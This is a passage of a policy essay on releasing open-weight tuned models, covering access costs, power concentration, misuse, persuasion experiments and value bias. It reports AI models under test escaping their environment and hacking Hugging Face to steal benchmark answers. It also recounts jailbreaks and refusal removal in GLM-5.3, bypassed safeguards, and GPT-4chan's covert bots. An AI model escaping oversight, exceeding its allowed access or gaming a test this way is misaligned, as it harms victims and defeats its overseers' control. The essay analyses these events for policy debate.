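The legal reasons are strongest for pre-training data, which contains the writing of millions of people who never agreed to its publication. They hardly apply to a constitution or to the instructions a company gives its raters. Preference data falls in between. Developers often commission or generate it themselves, but it may include users' conversations, and a good set is expensive to make and valuable to competitors. A company could therefore withhold its pre-training text and still publish most of what outsiders need to understand how it deliberately tuned the model's values. It could give auditors confidential access to data it can't publish, as IBM does.

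IBM's score of 95 shows that a large company can disclose nearly everything on the Index's list and stay in business. But IBM put the total cost of its 8-billion-weight Granite model at about $10 million, and its customers are businesses that want assurances about training data. A company that has spent far more on a frontier model, and sells mainly to consumers, has more to lose from disclosure and fewer customers asking for it.

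## Who gains access when tuned models are released

Most people could do little with a base model, because they would first have to collect examples and tune it into an assistant. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release* that this takes human labour and time as well as computing power. A clinic or a local newspaper rarely has these to spare. If the developer publishes the tuned version, either organisation can start asking it questions straight away.

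People who download a tuned model still need some way to run it. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish release, which makes a model available, from access, which depends on whether people can use it. They divide access into three axes. Resourcing covers the hardware and money needed to run a model. Technical usability covers the skills, interfaces and tools needed to operate and adapt it. Utility is how much people get out of it, which depends on things like the languages it handles, how much text it can take in and how well its developer documented it.

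### What it takes to run a model

A computer needs enough memory to hold all of a model's weights. For $N$ weights stored at $b$ bytes each, the memory is

$$M = N \times b.$$

A model with 8 billion weights, such as the smaller Apertus, takes up 16 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits (2 bytes) per weight. Rounding each weight to 4 bits cuts this to 4 gigabytes. Running a model takes about 20% more memory than storing it, according to Solaiman and colleagues, so the rounded version needs about 5 gigabytes, which an ordinary laptop has.

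Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 to work at 4 bits, so its 2.8 trillion weights should take up 1,400 gigabytes. The download is 1,561 gigabytes, partly because Moonshot AI kept some parts of the model at higher precision, as SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* explains. With the extra 20%, K3 needs about 1,870 gigabytes, nearly 400 times as much as the laptop model.

K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights for any one token. Most of its layers contain 896 groups of weights, called experts, and use 16 of them for each token. This saves a lot of computation but no memory, because the next token may use different experts.

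vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of a popular program for running open models, reports that K3 barely fits on a machine with eight of Nvidia's B300 processors. The cloud company Hyperstack got it working on 32 older H100s, which the official instructions don't list, at a price of $64 an hour. That comes to about $46,000 a month.

Most users will pay a host instead. Moonshot AI charges $15 per million output tokens. If we ignore the charge for input, Hyperstack's machines would need to produce about 1,200 tokens a second to justify $64 an hour. On 16 newer processors, vLLM generated 118 tokens a second for a single user, or 370 with a small helper model that guesses several tokens ahead. A private copy of K3 therefore makes financial sense only for an organisation that keeps it busy with many requests at once.

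| | Tuned model with 8 billion weights | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory to run it at about 4 bits | 5 gigabytes | 1,870 gigabytes |
| Smallest practical hardware | A laptop | Eight B300 processors |
| Memory to fine-tune every weight | 64 gigabytes | 22,400 gigabytes |
| Technical usability | Free desktop tools | Specialist software and staff, or a host |
| Utility | Simpler or narrower tasks | Close to the best closed models on many benchmarks; reads images and about a million tokens of text |

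The fine-tuning figures in the table are extrapolations. Solaiman and colleagues report that fully fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, or about 8 bytes per weight, and the table applies that rate to both models. Low-rank adaptation needs much less.

A closed model with a good website, such as ChatGPT, is often easier to use than an open one because users only have to type. Someone who downloads weights has to set up software to run them. K3 also requires input in an exact format, which a separate program has to assemble. Tools such as Ollama handle most of this work for small models.

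People mostly download models they can run. Among models of known size on Hugging Face, those with fewer than 1 billion weights account for 83% of downloads to date, and those with over 100 billion account for 1%. These figures come from Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, as covered in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Many of the small models are search or sorting tools rather than assistants, so the figures overstate demand for small chatbots.

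### What people do with open models

A model on an organisation's own machines can work without an internet connection, and confidential text stays on those machines. The organisation can also keep the same version for as long as it wants. For example, a law firm that has checked how a model summarises contracts doesn't have to repeat the check, as it would if an outside host replaced the model.

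Speakers of languages that large companies neglect may benefit too, but this depends on the model. Solaiman and colleagues compared the languages listed for four leading models of early 2025. DeepSeek-V3's list had 71 languages, including Amharic, Kyrgyz and Zulu, which were missing from the other three. Llama 3.1, also open-weight, had 8, compared with 27 for GPT-4 and 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The lists don't measure how well the models write in each language. More generally, open weights let speakers fine-tune a model on their own texts without waiting for a company to see a market.

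The table shows why researchers run so many fine-tuning experiments on small models. A single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, which cost about $25,000 in 2025, can retrain every weight of an 8-billion-weight model. Access to the weights also lets researchers audit a model's values without the developer's permission.

Outsiders can also make a large model cheaper for everyone to run. Moonshot AI published fast code for one of K3's components, and an independent programmer, Shikhar Mishra, rewrote it to run better on H100s. The vLLM team tested his changes within a day, refined them and added them to vLLM. These contributions built on each other, which Amodei doubts can happen in AI to the same degree as in software. But they improved the software that runs the model and didn't require merging two sets of weights.

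For firms, the main attraction is often price. *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's autumn report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, lists GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, at $4.40 per million output tokens and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at $50. A firm that generates 200 million output tokens a month would pay $880 for GLM-5.2 and $10,000 for Claude Fable 5.

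Whether the cheaper model, GLM-5.2, is good enough depends on the work. It beat Fable 5 in a test of designing web pages in one attempt, but on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, Moonshot AI lists it at 46.2 and Fable 5 at 70.0. Many firms now send easy tasks to cheap models and save the expensive ones for hard tasks. 龙 reports in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* that open models handled nearly a third of AI requests on the cloud platform Vercel in June 2026, and that UBS analysts found about 60% of firms were limiting their AI spending in some way. A firm that rents an open model through a cloud platform saves money but gives up the privacy of running its own copy.

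### How Hugging Face investigated an attack with an open model

Over the weekend of 11 July 2026, an intruder broke into Hugging Face's systems by uploading a malicious dataset that made one of the company's servers run the intruder's code. The intruder then collected credentials and moved into several internal computer clusters. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the intruder as a system of AI agents that carried out many thousands of actions without human direction. The company's monitoring, which uses language models to sort through security alerts, detected the break-in.

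The security team had a log of more than 17,000 events and needed to know what the intruder had reached. It first sent the log to leading closed models through commercial APIs. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a DeepLearning.AI article, identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. The provider's safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

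The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so the log and the credentials in it never left the company's systems. It used the model to reconstruct the timeline, identify which credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the intrusion. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on a hacking benchmark, with their refusals reduced for the test. The models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers. The attack came from a closed developer's models, and another closed developer's safeguards hindered the defence.

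Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission" (*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, 2026). David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, concluded that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle. Hugging Face was more cautious in its disclosure, writing that the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

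Having the weights let the team avoid blocked requests and keep the stolen credentials private. OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep their weights closed, address blocked requests by offering approved defenders their most capable models for cybersecurity, as SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* explains. OpenAI gave Hugging Face this access after the attack. But a defender has to be approved before it needs the help, and it would still be sending its secrets to another company.

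Few victims of an attack are as well prepared as Hugging Face, whose business is open models. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights, according to Forkast, so even at 4 bits per weight it needs about 450 gigabytes of memory to run. When a reader of the disclosure asked what smaller organisations could do, another replied that four of Nvidia's Spark desktop computers would be enough. This is plausible, since each has 128 gigabytes of memory, but someone would still have to set them up and direct the analysis. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a model tested and ready before an incident.

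The Hugging Face case is good evidence that a weaker model a team can use may be more useful to it than a stronger one that refuses. But it is a single case, reported by a company that profits from open models, and Hugging Face published no comparison between GLM-5.2's analysis and that of a closed model with its safeguards relaxed. Because GLM-5.2 handled attack code without refusing, an attacker could have used it too.

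### Whether release disperses power

Supporters of open release often argue that it takes power away from the few companies that host the best models. Events in June 2026 partly support this. After reports that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards on hacking, US officials applied export controls that stopped Anthropic from distributing that model and Mythos 5, according to Forlini. Such a decision can cut customers off from a hosted model, but nobody can switch off a copy on their own machines.

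In a 2024 article in *Nature*, David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West replied to the broader claim. They accept that the most open releases allow some outside oversight and let people reuse and extend models. But they argue that a company also needs computing power, data, labour and a way to reach customers, and that a few large companies control most of these. They conclude that openness alone does not change the concentration of power in AI, and that large companies can use talk of openness to strengthen their position.

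Downloads have shifted toward unaffiliated developers. At the end of 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had up to 60% of downloads on Hugging Face, according to The Decoder. Hugging Face (2026) reported that companies' share of model development had fallen from about 70% before 2022 to 37% in 2025, while unaffiliated developers' share of downloads had risen from 17% to 39%. However, many of these individuals and small groups compress, adapt and redistribute models that companies trained. They have gained power over which versions people use but still depend on companies for new models.

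The lead has also passed from American to Chinese developers, though estimates of their shares differ widely.

| Source of the count | Period | Chinese share | American share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford researchers | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| Hugging Face | February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% |

The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* reports the Stanford count, and DonanımHaber's *Çin'in açık kaynaklı yapay zekâ stratejisi meyve verdi* reports Hugging Face's, which it says covers only large language models. China is slightly ahead in both, but the two countries' combined share is 33% in one and 77.5% in the other, probably mostly because the counts treat other kinds of model and uploads by individuals differently. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which separately counted about 1,500 leading language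 models, found that Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads by August 2025 and led by more than 400 million in March 2026.

Fortune (2026) reports Hugging Face figures from August showing that Google's models had 418 million downloads in 2026 and Meta's had 227 million. Fortune credits Alibaba's Qwen models with 3 billion downloads, possibly over a longer period. By late November, Hugging Face counted more than 170,000 models derived from Qwen. Alibaba had claimed over 300,000 in August, presumably using a looser definition.

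In July 2026, 1.5% of the models on the site accounted for 99.2% of downloads, and 85.6% had fewer than 200 downloads each. But that 1.5% is still about 44,000 of nearly 3 million models, far more than any group of closed hosts offers. Download counts are a rough measure of influence, since a company may download a model once and serve it to a million people, while an automated system may download the same file every day.

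The evidence on computing power fits Widder, Whittaker and West's argument better. Nvidia and AMD each published over 200 new model repositories in 2026, more than any other company, and 华尔街见闻 reports that many of them are optimised for the company's own chips. Even well-funded American developers often start from someone else's weights. Most American open models with over 100 billion weights released in the first seven months of the year were adapted from Chinese models.

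Alibaba's large share of downloads gives it less control than a host with the same share would have, because firms keep the copies they download. Its power is over future releases. Leading open models match the scores of the best closed ones two to five months later, according to 凤凰网, and they keep up only because a few companies keep publishing new ones. If Alibaba stopped, people could keep using and adapting the old models, but few could afford to train a replacement.

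## How released tuned models can be misused

An attacker could use GLM-5.2 as freely as Hugging Face did. People can misuse a released model by removing the values its developer put in, adding harmful ones through fine-tuning, or using it unchanged.

Someone who removes a model's values usually wants an ability it already has, such as finding flaws in software, and sees the values as an obstacle. A propagandist or fraudster may instead want the model for its values. A model tuned to argue for a party is useful to that party's covert campaign without any changes, and a model tuned to be warm and caring could help a fraudster win a victim's trust.

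### What a developer gives up at release

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model OpenAI released later that year. People now download it over 3 million times a month, and if it had the same fault, OpenAI could not recall those copies.

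A host can also watch for abuse. Anthropic screens requests to its models for signs of hacking or work on biological weapons, and can close the accounts responsible, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026). Anyone who runs an open-weight model privately can leave such filters off. Tse and colleagues write that a host can mark text as AI-generated, while a private copy can produce unmarked text. This makes a covert campaign harder to recognise and trace.

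Z.ai described this loss when it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Its hosted service blocked abusive requests before they reached the model, checked the purpose of a task while the model worked on it, and relied on the model's trained refusals. The company said only the trained refusals would still work once the weights were open, according to *Anthropic报告点名智谱GLM-5.3 称其网络安全能力增强* in the Chinese financial newspaper 证券时报. Z.ai held back the download for two weeks, mainly to test and strengthen the model.

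Some oversight is still possible after a release. Kapoor and colleagues point out that many people run open models through commercial hosts, which know which models they are serving and could help developers monitor them. Such monitoring works best for the largest models, because few people can run those privately. Hosts can't monitor a model with 8 billion weights that a campaign worker runs on a laptop.

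Kapoor and colleagues also warn against assuming that hosted models are safe. A fair comparison with open-weight models has to count hosted models' safeguard failures, such as the reported bypassing of Fable 5's protections that led to export controls in June 2026.

### Stripping out the developer's values

People can cheaply remove the safety training from open weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face hosts thousands of these altered models, including hundreds made from gpt-oss. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 may resist manipulative prompts better than other Chinese open-weight models it had tested, but added that this resistance would not protect a copy that someone runs on their own machines. Casper and colleagues believe that enough further training can undo any model's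 safeguards, and that developers can therefore only hope to make undoing them tedious.

Moral and political values are probably not much harder to remove by retraining. Maiya and colleagues trained personas that persisted when the models were told to stop role-playing, but they did not try to train those personas away. Perplexity removed most of the censorship from DeepSeek-R1 by retraining it, which many people would call an improvement. If a developer found a way to make a good charter permanent, governments could use the same method to protect censorship from retraining.

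How dangerous a model stripped of its safeguards is depends on what it can do. OpenAI tried to measure this before releasing gpt-oss, and in July 2025 it delayed the release for more safety testing. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with other models. The tuned model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. It advanced what open-weight models could do in biology only slightly, if at all.

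This was a better test than asking the finished model harmful questions, because it allowed for what an attacker might do afterwards. But OpenAI chose the test, carried it out and judged the result. A later attacker may have better methods than OpenAI had in 2025. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and published no comparable evaluation. OpenAI's test also didn't cover political persuasion, which matters more for a model tuned to hold particular views.

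A year later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported less reassuring results from Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 in isolated environments. On a benchmark of flaws in the software that runs code in Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 produced a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%), and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56 (13.7%). If the attempts were independent, a gap that small could easily be due to chance. Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, whereas anyone can download GLM-5.3.

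Anthropic's testers used simple techniques to get GLM-5.3 to comply with malicious requests in 64% to 100% of cases, depending on the technique. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that the testers also made a version of GLM-5.3 with weakened refusals. Its refusal rate fell from over 90% to about 3% on one set of harmful requests and 2% on another, while its general scientific ability stayed about the same. Other developers had published altered versions within days of the model's release.

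The comparison with Claude is not fully equivalent because customers cannot alter Claude's weights, which rules out the most effective attack on GLM-5.3. This supports Anthropic's point about open weights, but it is weak evidence about which company trained its model to refuse more firmly. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it competes with Z.ai and sells hosted access. However, CAISI separately assessed GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far, about four months behind the best American models, and Anthropic considers its own findings broadly consistent with this.

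证券时报 quotes no reply from Z.ai to Anthropic's report. It does mention Z.ai's safety measures and the company's statement in September that 100 security firms and other organisations had built GLM models into their products and work. Z.ai co-wrote Tse and colleagues' framework, which lists the removal of safeguards among the risks of open weights, so the company doesn't dispute that safeguards can be removed.

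In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months. GLM-5.2 performed about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, but was closer to Opus 4.5, released the previous November, on longer simulated attacks. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

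That gap is roughly how long defenders have to prepare after an ability appears in a closed model and before it appears in one that anybody can download. If both estimates are right, the gap shrank by two or three months in about a year.

### GPT-4chan

In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, made GPT-4chan, a model whose values almost everyone would call harmful. He started with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights from the research group EleutherAI. He fine-tuned it on three and a half years of posts from /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan known for racist and extremist content. Other researchers had published the posts as a dataset. GPT-4chan wrote political opinions, conspiracy theories, insults and threats in the board's style.

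In June Kilcher connected the model to bots that posted on /pol/ without disclosing that they were bots. The bots wrote about 15,000 posts in a day. Some users agreed with them, some argued with them, and others suspected a machine and tried to expose it. Kilcher also put the weights on Hugging Face, where visitors could download the model or try it on its web page.

More than 300 people who worked in technology signed a petition condemning the deployment. The signatories accepted that researchers can have good reasons to train a model on toxic text, such as learning to detect it, but saw no good reason for deploying the bots among people who had not agreed to take part. Hugging Face first restricted access to the model and then disabled it. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, joined the discussion on the model's page, which was unusual.

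Kilcher called the bots a prank and described them as mild by the board's standards. He wanted other researchers to be able to study the model, and pointed out that it scored higher than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, the test of common falsehoods. That score is a better reason to doubt the test than to defend the model. His point about the board is stronger, because a few thousand more hateful posts probably made little difference on /pol/, and critics did not measure any harm there. But the same model could have done a great deal of harm in a support group for teenagers, and Kilcher could not control where people used it once he had published it.

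GPT-4chan was also very transparent. The starting model, fine-tuning data and weights were all public, so outsiders could see exactly what had gone into it and why it wrote as it did, but this did not make it any less harmful. Publishing them revealed less than it would for a model with hidden values, because the name Kilcher gave the model already indicated its values.

Hugging Face's removal of the model made it harder to find but did not affect existing copies. Deleting every copy would not have achieved much either, because GPT-J and the dataset were still available and someone with modest skills could have repeated the tuning. Refusing to host a harmful model mainly stops casual users, and keeps the site from promoting it.

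### Persuasion by models that work as intended

A propagandist may not need to alter a model. The best evidence on how much tuning adds to a model's persuasiveness is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments in which almost 77,000 people in Britain discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. The researchers measured how far people's agreement with a position moved on a 100-point scale.

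Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in training computation. Further training for persuasion could do more, raising a model's effect by as much as 51%, and a well-chosen instruction raised it by as much as 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which people often fear most, added less than a point.

Small open models matter most here. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a separate scoring model on tens of thousands of earlier conversations and used it to choose among a model's possible replies. This made Llama 3.1 8B about as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o, then a leading closed model. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on persuasive conversations helped much less. A group that could not afford to train a frontier model could therefore match one from the previous year at persuasion, on its own hardware and without a host's safeguards.

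The models persuaded mostly by presenting many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive generally made more of those claims false. The most persuasive combination of methods moved people's views by almost 16 points on average, and about 30% of the model's claims were inaccurate. Nobody had told the models to lie, so someone who tunes a model only to persuade could spread falsehoods without intending to.

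A campaign would probably have smaller effects than these, because the researchers paid people to take part, and most voters would not spend several minutes discussing pensions with a stranger's chatbot. But when the researchers contacted some of the participants a month later, more than a third of the change remained.

The scoring model can escape an audit because it is separate from the language model and doesn't change that model's weights. An auditor who inspected the copy of Llama would find the ordinary published version and could wrongly conclude that nobody had tuned the system for persuasion.

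### The marginal risk of a party-line model

Whether such a model is dangerous to publish depends on its marginal risk, which Kapoor and colleagues define as the risk a release adds to what existing models and technologies already make possible. They propose six steps for estimating it, borrowed from threat analysis in computer security. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six studies were not necessarily wrong, but on their own they did not show that open models had increased the risk.

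The table shows the six steps applied to an invented case in which a developer has tuned a small model to argue persuasively for one party's policies and is considering publishing the weights.

| Step | Application to the party-line model |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | A campaign contractor runs thousands of accounts that pose as ordinary voters and start conversations before an election |
| Existing risk | Parties already use canvassers, advertising and paid commenters, and can instruct a general-purpose model to argue for them |
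| Existing defences | Social networks remove fake accounts, hosts can ban customers, and electoral law limits some spending and advertising |
| Evidence of marginal risk | Persuasion experiments show that tuning can help small models; evidence from real campaigns is much thinner |
| Ease of new defences | Networks can limit automated accounts and check factual claims, but can't rely on marks in the text |
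| Uncertainty and assumptions | Whether voters would reply, how long the effect would last, and whether rival campaigns would do the same |

The result depends heavily on what the campaign could have done without the release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the contractor's accounts approach 100,000 voters and 2% of them finish a conversation. If the tuned model moves each of these 2,000 people by 9 points, the total shift is 18,000 points. An older open model that the contractor could have downloaded anyway would have moved them by 6 points each. With $n$ for the number of finished conversations and $e$ for the average shift, the marginal effect is

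$$n\,(e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}) = 2{,}000 \times (9 - 6) = 6{,}000,$$

or a third of the total. If the only alternative were human canvassers who could manage 200 conversations with a shift of 8 points each, they would achieve 1,600 points, and the release would account for 91% of the total. If the contractor could easily tune the older model to be just as persuasive, the release would add almost nothing except convenience.

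For a small party-line model today, the last case usually fits best. Capable open models and fine-tuning tools are free, and a party's speeches and leaflets provide plenty of training examples, so publication would mostly save the contractor some work. The exception is a model trained on data that others don't have. Few campaigns could obtain tens of thousands of conversations with a measured change of opinion for each. Weights trained on such data, or a scoring model like Hackenburg and colleagues', would give a campaign much more than weights trained on a manifesto.

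The framework's designers acknowledge that it does not weigh a release's risks against its benefits and can't account for dangers that nobody has thought of. Its conclusions also go out of date. In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk of hackers automating the search for software flaws, because they knew of no case in which attackers had used the models successfully for this. One of their stated assumptions was that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved, and that needs checking again after the GLM-5.3 results. In the same paper, they found a considerable marginal risk from image models that people use to make sexual pictures of real people without consent, because there was already clear evidence of harm.

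### Defenders and existing models

Supporters of open weights answer that defenders benefit too, which is plainly true in hacking. Hugging Face's own investigation is one example, and the 100 organisations that use GLM models are presumably mostly defenders. Fasano and colleagues agree that GLM-5.3's abilities can help people secure their systems. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for selected defenders, users of Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. A developer can therefore help defenders without publishing weights, though only the defenders it selects.

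This answer is weaker for value-tuned models. A browser's maintainer can fix a flaw for everyone once a defender finds it, but there is no equivalent fix for a voter who has had a misleading conversation. Defenders can train a detector on examples from a party-line model, a use the GPT-4chan petition accepted in principle, but a propagandist can change the model's style and keep its message. A rival party could release its own persuasive model. The two would offset each other only if they reached the same people and were equally persuasive, and those people might then have heard twice as many false claims.

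Supporters also answer that comparable models already exist, an argument OpenAI relied on in part when it released gpt-oss. This is a good answer for most value-tuned models, since they are small and easy to reproduce, but it doesn't work for the first model of its kind that anyone can download. GLM-5.3 was close to American models in ability, but Kumari notes that some of the models in CAISI's comparison were available only to vetted users. Those restricted models don't give an ordinary criminal the same ability.

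There is a further problem if every developer uses the argument in turn. Suppose each release adds only 5% to what attackers could do with the models before it, which any developer could reasonably call insubstantial. After ten releases the increase is

$$1.05^{10} - 1 \approx 63\%,$$

although each developer correctly reported a small marginal risk. Özcan and colleagues make a similar criticism of OpenAI's decision, which they describe as based on a moving target. A developer could avoid this by comparing its model with those available on a fixed date as well as with the latest ones.

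A model's large size still prevents some misuse. Tse and colleagues expect the risk from the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, since few others can run them. Size offers little protection against misuse for persuasion, because the Llama model in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments was small.

### Keeping knowledge out of the training data

Stripping away a model's refusals cannot bring out dangerous knowledge that the model never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, tests this idea by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after filtering out text that could help someone make a biological weapon. The filtered models knew much less about the subject, and their other abilities did not suffer noticeably. They also resisted being taught the missing material through 10,000 steps of further training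 on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with earlier kinds of protection could withstand.

The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model, but it threw out many harmless documents. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies in a conversation or that it finds with a search tool. Wallace and colleagues also found one form of filtering ineffective when they studied gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues, several of whom also wrote *Deep Ignorance*, suggest that whether filtering works may depend on details of how the developer does it, which model cards seldom disclose.

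Filtering training data works best when the dangerous knowledge forms a separate field that ordinary users rarely need. Hacking is harder to filter because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. For tendencies such as toxicity or the willingness to refuse harmful requests, Casper and colleagues conclude from existing research that filtering does not provide lasting protection. A model never trained on a hateful forum can still learn to imitate one from a few examples.

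Most misuse of a value-tuned model depends on tendencies such as arguing for a political party. To prevent that tendency entirely, a developer would have to remove political speeches, newspaper columns and much of history from the training data, which would leave the model poor at helping people understand politics. Even then, a propagandist's fine-tuning examples would put the party's arguments back. Nie and colleagues shifted models' judgments by fine-tuning them on survey questions based on just 594 statements, while the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood fine-tuning on far more text.

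## How a released model can impose its makers' values

A released model can influence people even when nobody misuses it. For example, a charity might install an open-weight assistant to help its staff write reports, and the assistant's text might slightly favor one side of the debate whenever a report mentions immigration. Nobody at the charity chose that bias, and probably nobody there knows about it.

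A released model can influence people with values they neither chose nor know about. For example, a clinic might use a chatbot advertised as giving Catholic answers without telling patients about its outlook, whereas someone who picks that chatbot for its Catholic answers has chosen its values. The makers may not have intended any influence. Bhatia and colleagues changed models' answers on immigration just by switching between two general instruction datasets.

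Setting a model's values without consulting other people is a more serious concern for questions on which reasonable people disagree, such as abortion or how much adults owe their parents. Few people would mind not being consulted about whether a model should refuse to help plan a murder.

### How values reach people who did not choose them

Most assistants will answer from a different point of view if asked, but users have little reason to ask unless they already suspect a slant, so the default matters a great deal. *Scopes of Alignment* (2025) argues that the leading developers' tuning methods produce a single set of values meant for every context and deployment. It blames this tuning, at least as much as pre-training, for models' bias towards dominant cultures. Having a model answer in another language doesn't solve the problem, because the moral outlook of multilingual models mostly reflects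 the languages with the most training text. A related experiment, *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), reports a similar effect on what people write.

Derivative models can inherit a default from their base model. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a paper from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, reports that Alibaba's Qwen models have more than 150,000 derivatives. It also claims that products built on Chinese models necessarily inherit their biases. This is too strong, since the Llama models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers showed clear censorship in one test and almost none in another. But a developer who adapts a model for customer service has no particular reason to check it for political views, and will probably leave them unchanged.

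People may also use a product without learning which model is inside it. OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to many models. By April 2026, models from Chinese companies handled more than 45% of its weekly traffic, the Manhattan Institute reports. Developers know which model they picked, but their customers may not. Among open models with more than 20 billion weights, 81% of Chinese releases and 29% of American ones use the permissive Apache 2.0 or MIT licence. Neither licence requires a company that runs a model on its own servers to tell customers which model it is. Meta's Llama licence, by contrast, requires products to display the words "Built with Llama".

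These routes often combine. In an invented case, a company that adapts a model has a 10% chance of changing its values, the firm that puts the result into a product has a 20% chance of overriding them with a system prompt, and a user has a 5% chance of asking for another point of view. If these chances are independent, the original values reach the user unchanged

$$0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.95 \approx 68\%$$

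of the time.

Hosted models reach people in much the same ways as released ones, since companies build products on them and train other models on their answers. But a host can change its model's default for everyone, for better or worse, while a released model's default stays in each product until the company that makes the product replaces it.

### Whether slanted models change opinions

The concern about a model's slant is mostly theoretical unless the slant affects users. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) ran one of the first large tests of this in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people in the US to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had a GPT-3 assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, with hidden instructions to argue for one side.

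In a survey afterwards, 45% of people whose assistant favoured social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The difference in average opinion was small, at 0.22 standard deviations. The assistant that criticised social media shifted average opinion by 0.19 standard deviations in the other direction.

The participants wrote 63% of their sentences without using a suggestion, so they had not just accepted whatever appeared on the screen. But few noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed, said its suggestions were unbalanced.

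In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), including some of the same researchers, describe two later experiments with 2,582 people. The assistant again made biased suggestions, this time on subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. People moved almost half a point towards the assistant's position on a five-point scale, and even those who accepted none of its suggestions were affected, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. People who instead read the same arguments as a list before writing moved less, according to a press summary, *Biased AI Autocomplete Shifts People's Opinions, and Warnings Do Not Help* (2026). Getting a suggestion mid-sentence may make the opinion feel more like the writer's own.

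In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Americans, half Republicans and half Democrats, talk to a version of GPT-3.5 with hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants acted as a mayor and divided money among four services, discussed the division with the model, then divided the money again. The table shows how the average share for each service changed, in percentage points, when the model's slant opposed the participant's party.

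| Service | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans' services | +5.5 | −1.8 |

All of these changes match the model's slant, though the last is small enough to be chance. Participants who noticed the bias were influenced about as much as those who didn't. People who said they knew more about AI were slightly less affected.

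In another task, participants discussed political topics that most of them knew little about. The neutral model moved participants from both parties towards the liberal side on policies that liberals usually support, so a model without an obvious slant can still shift opinions. The model may simply have given people good reasons to support those policies.

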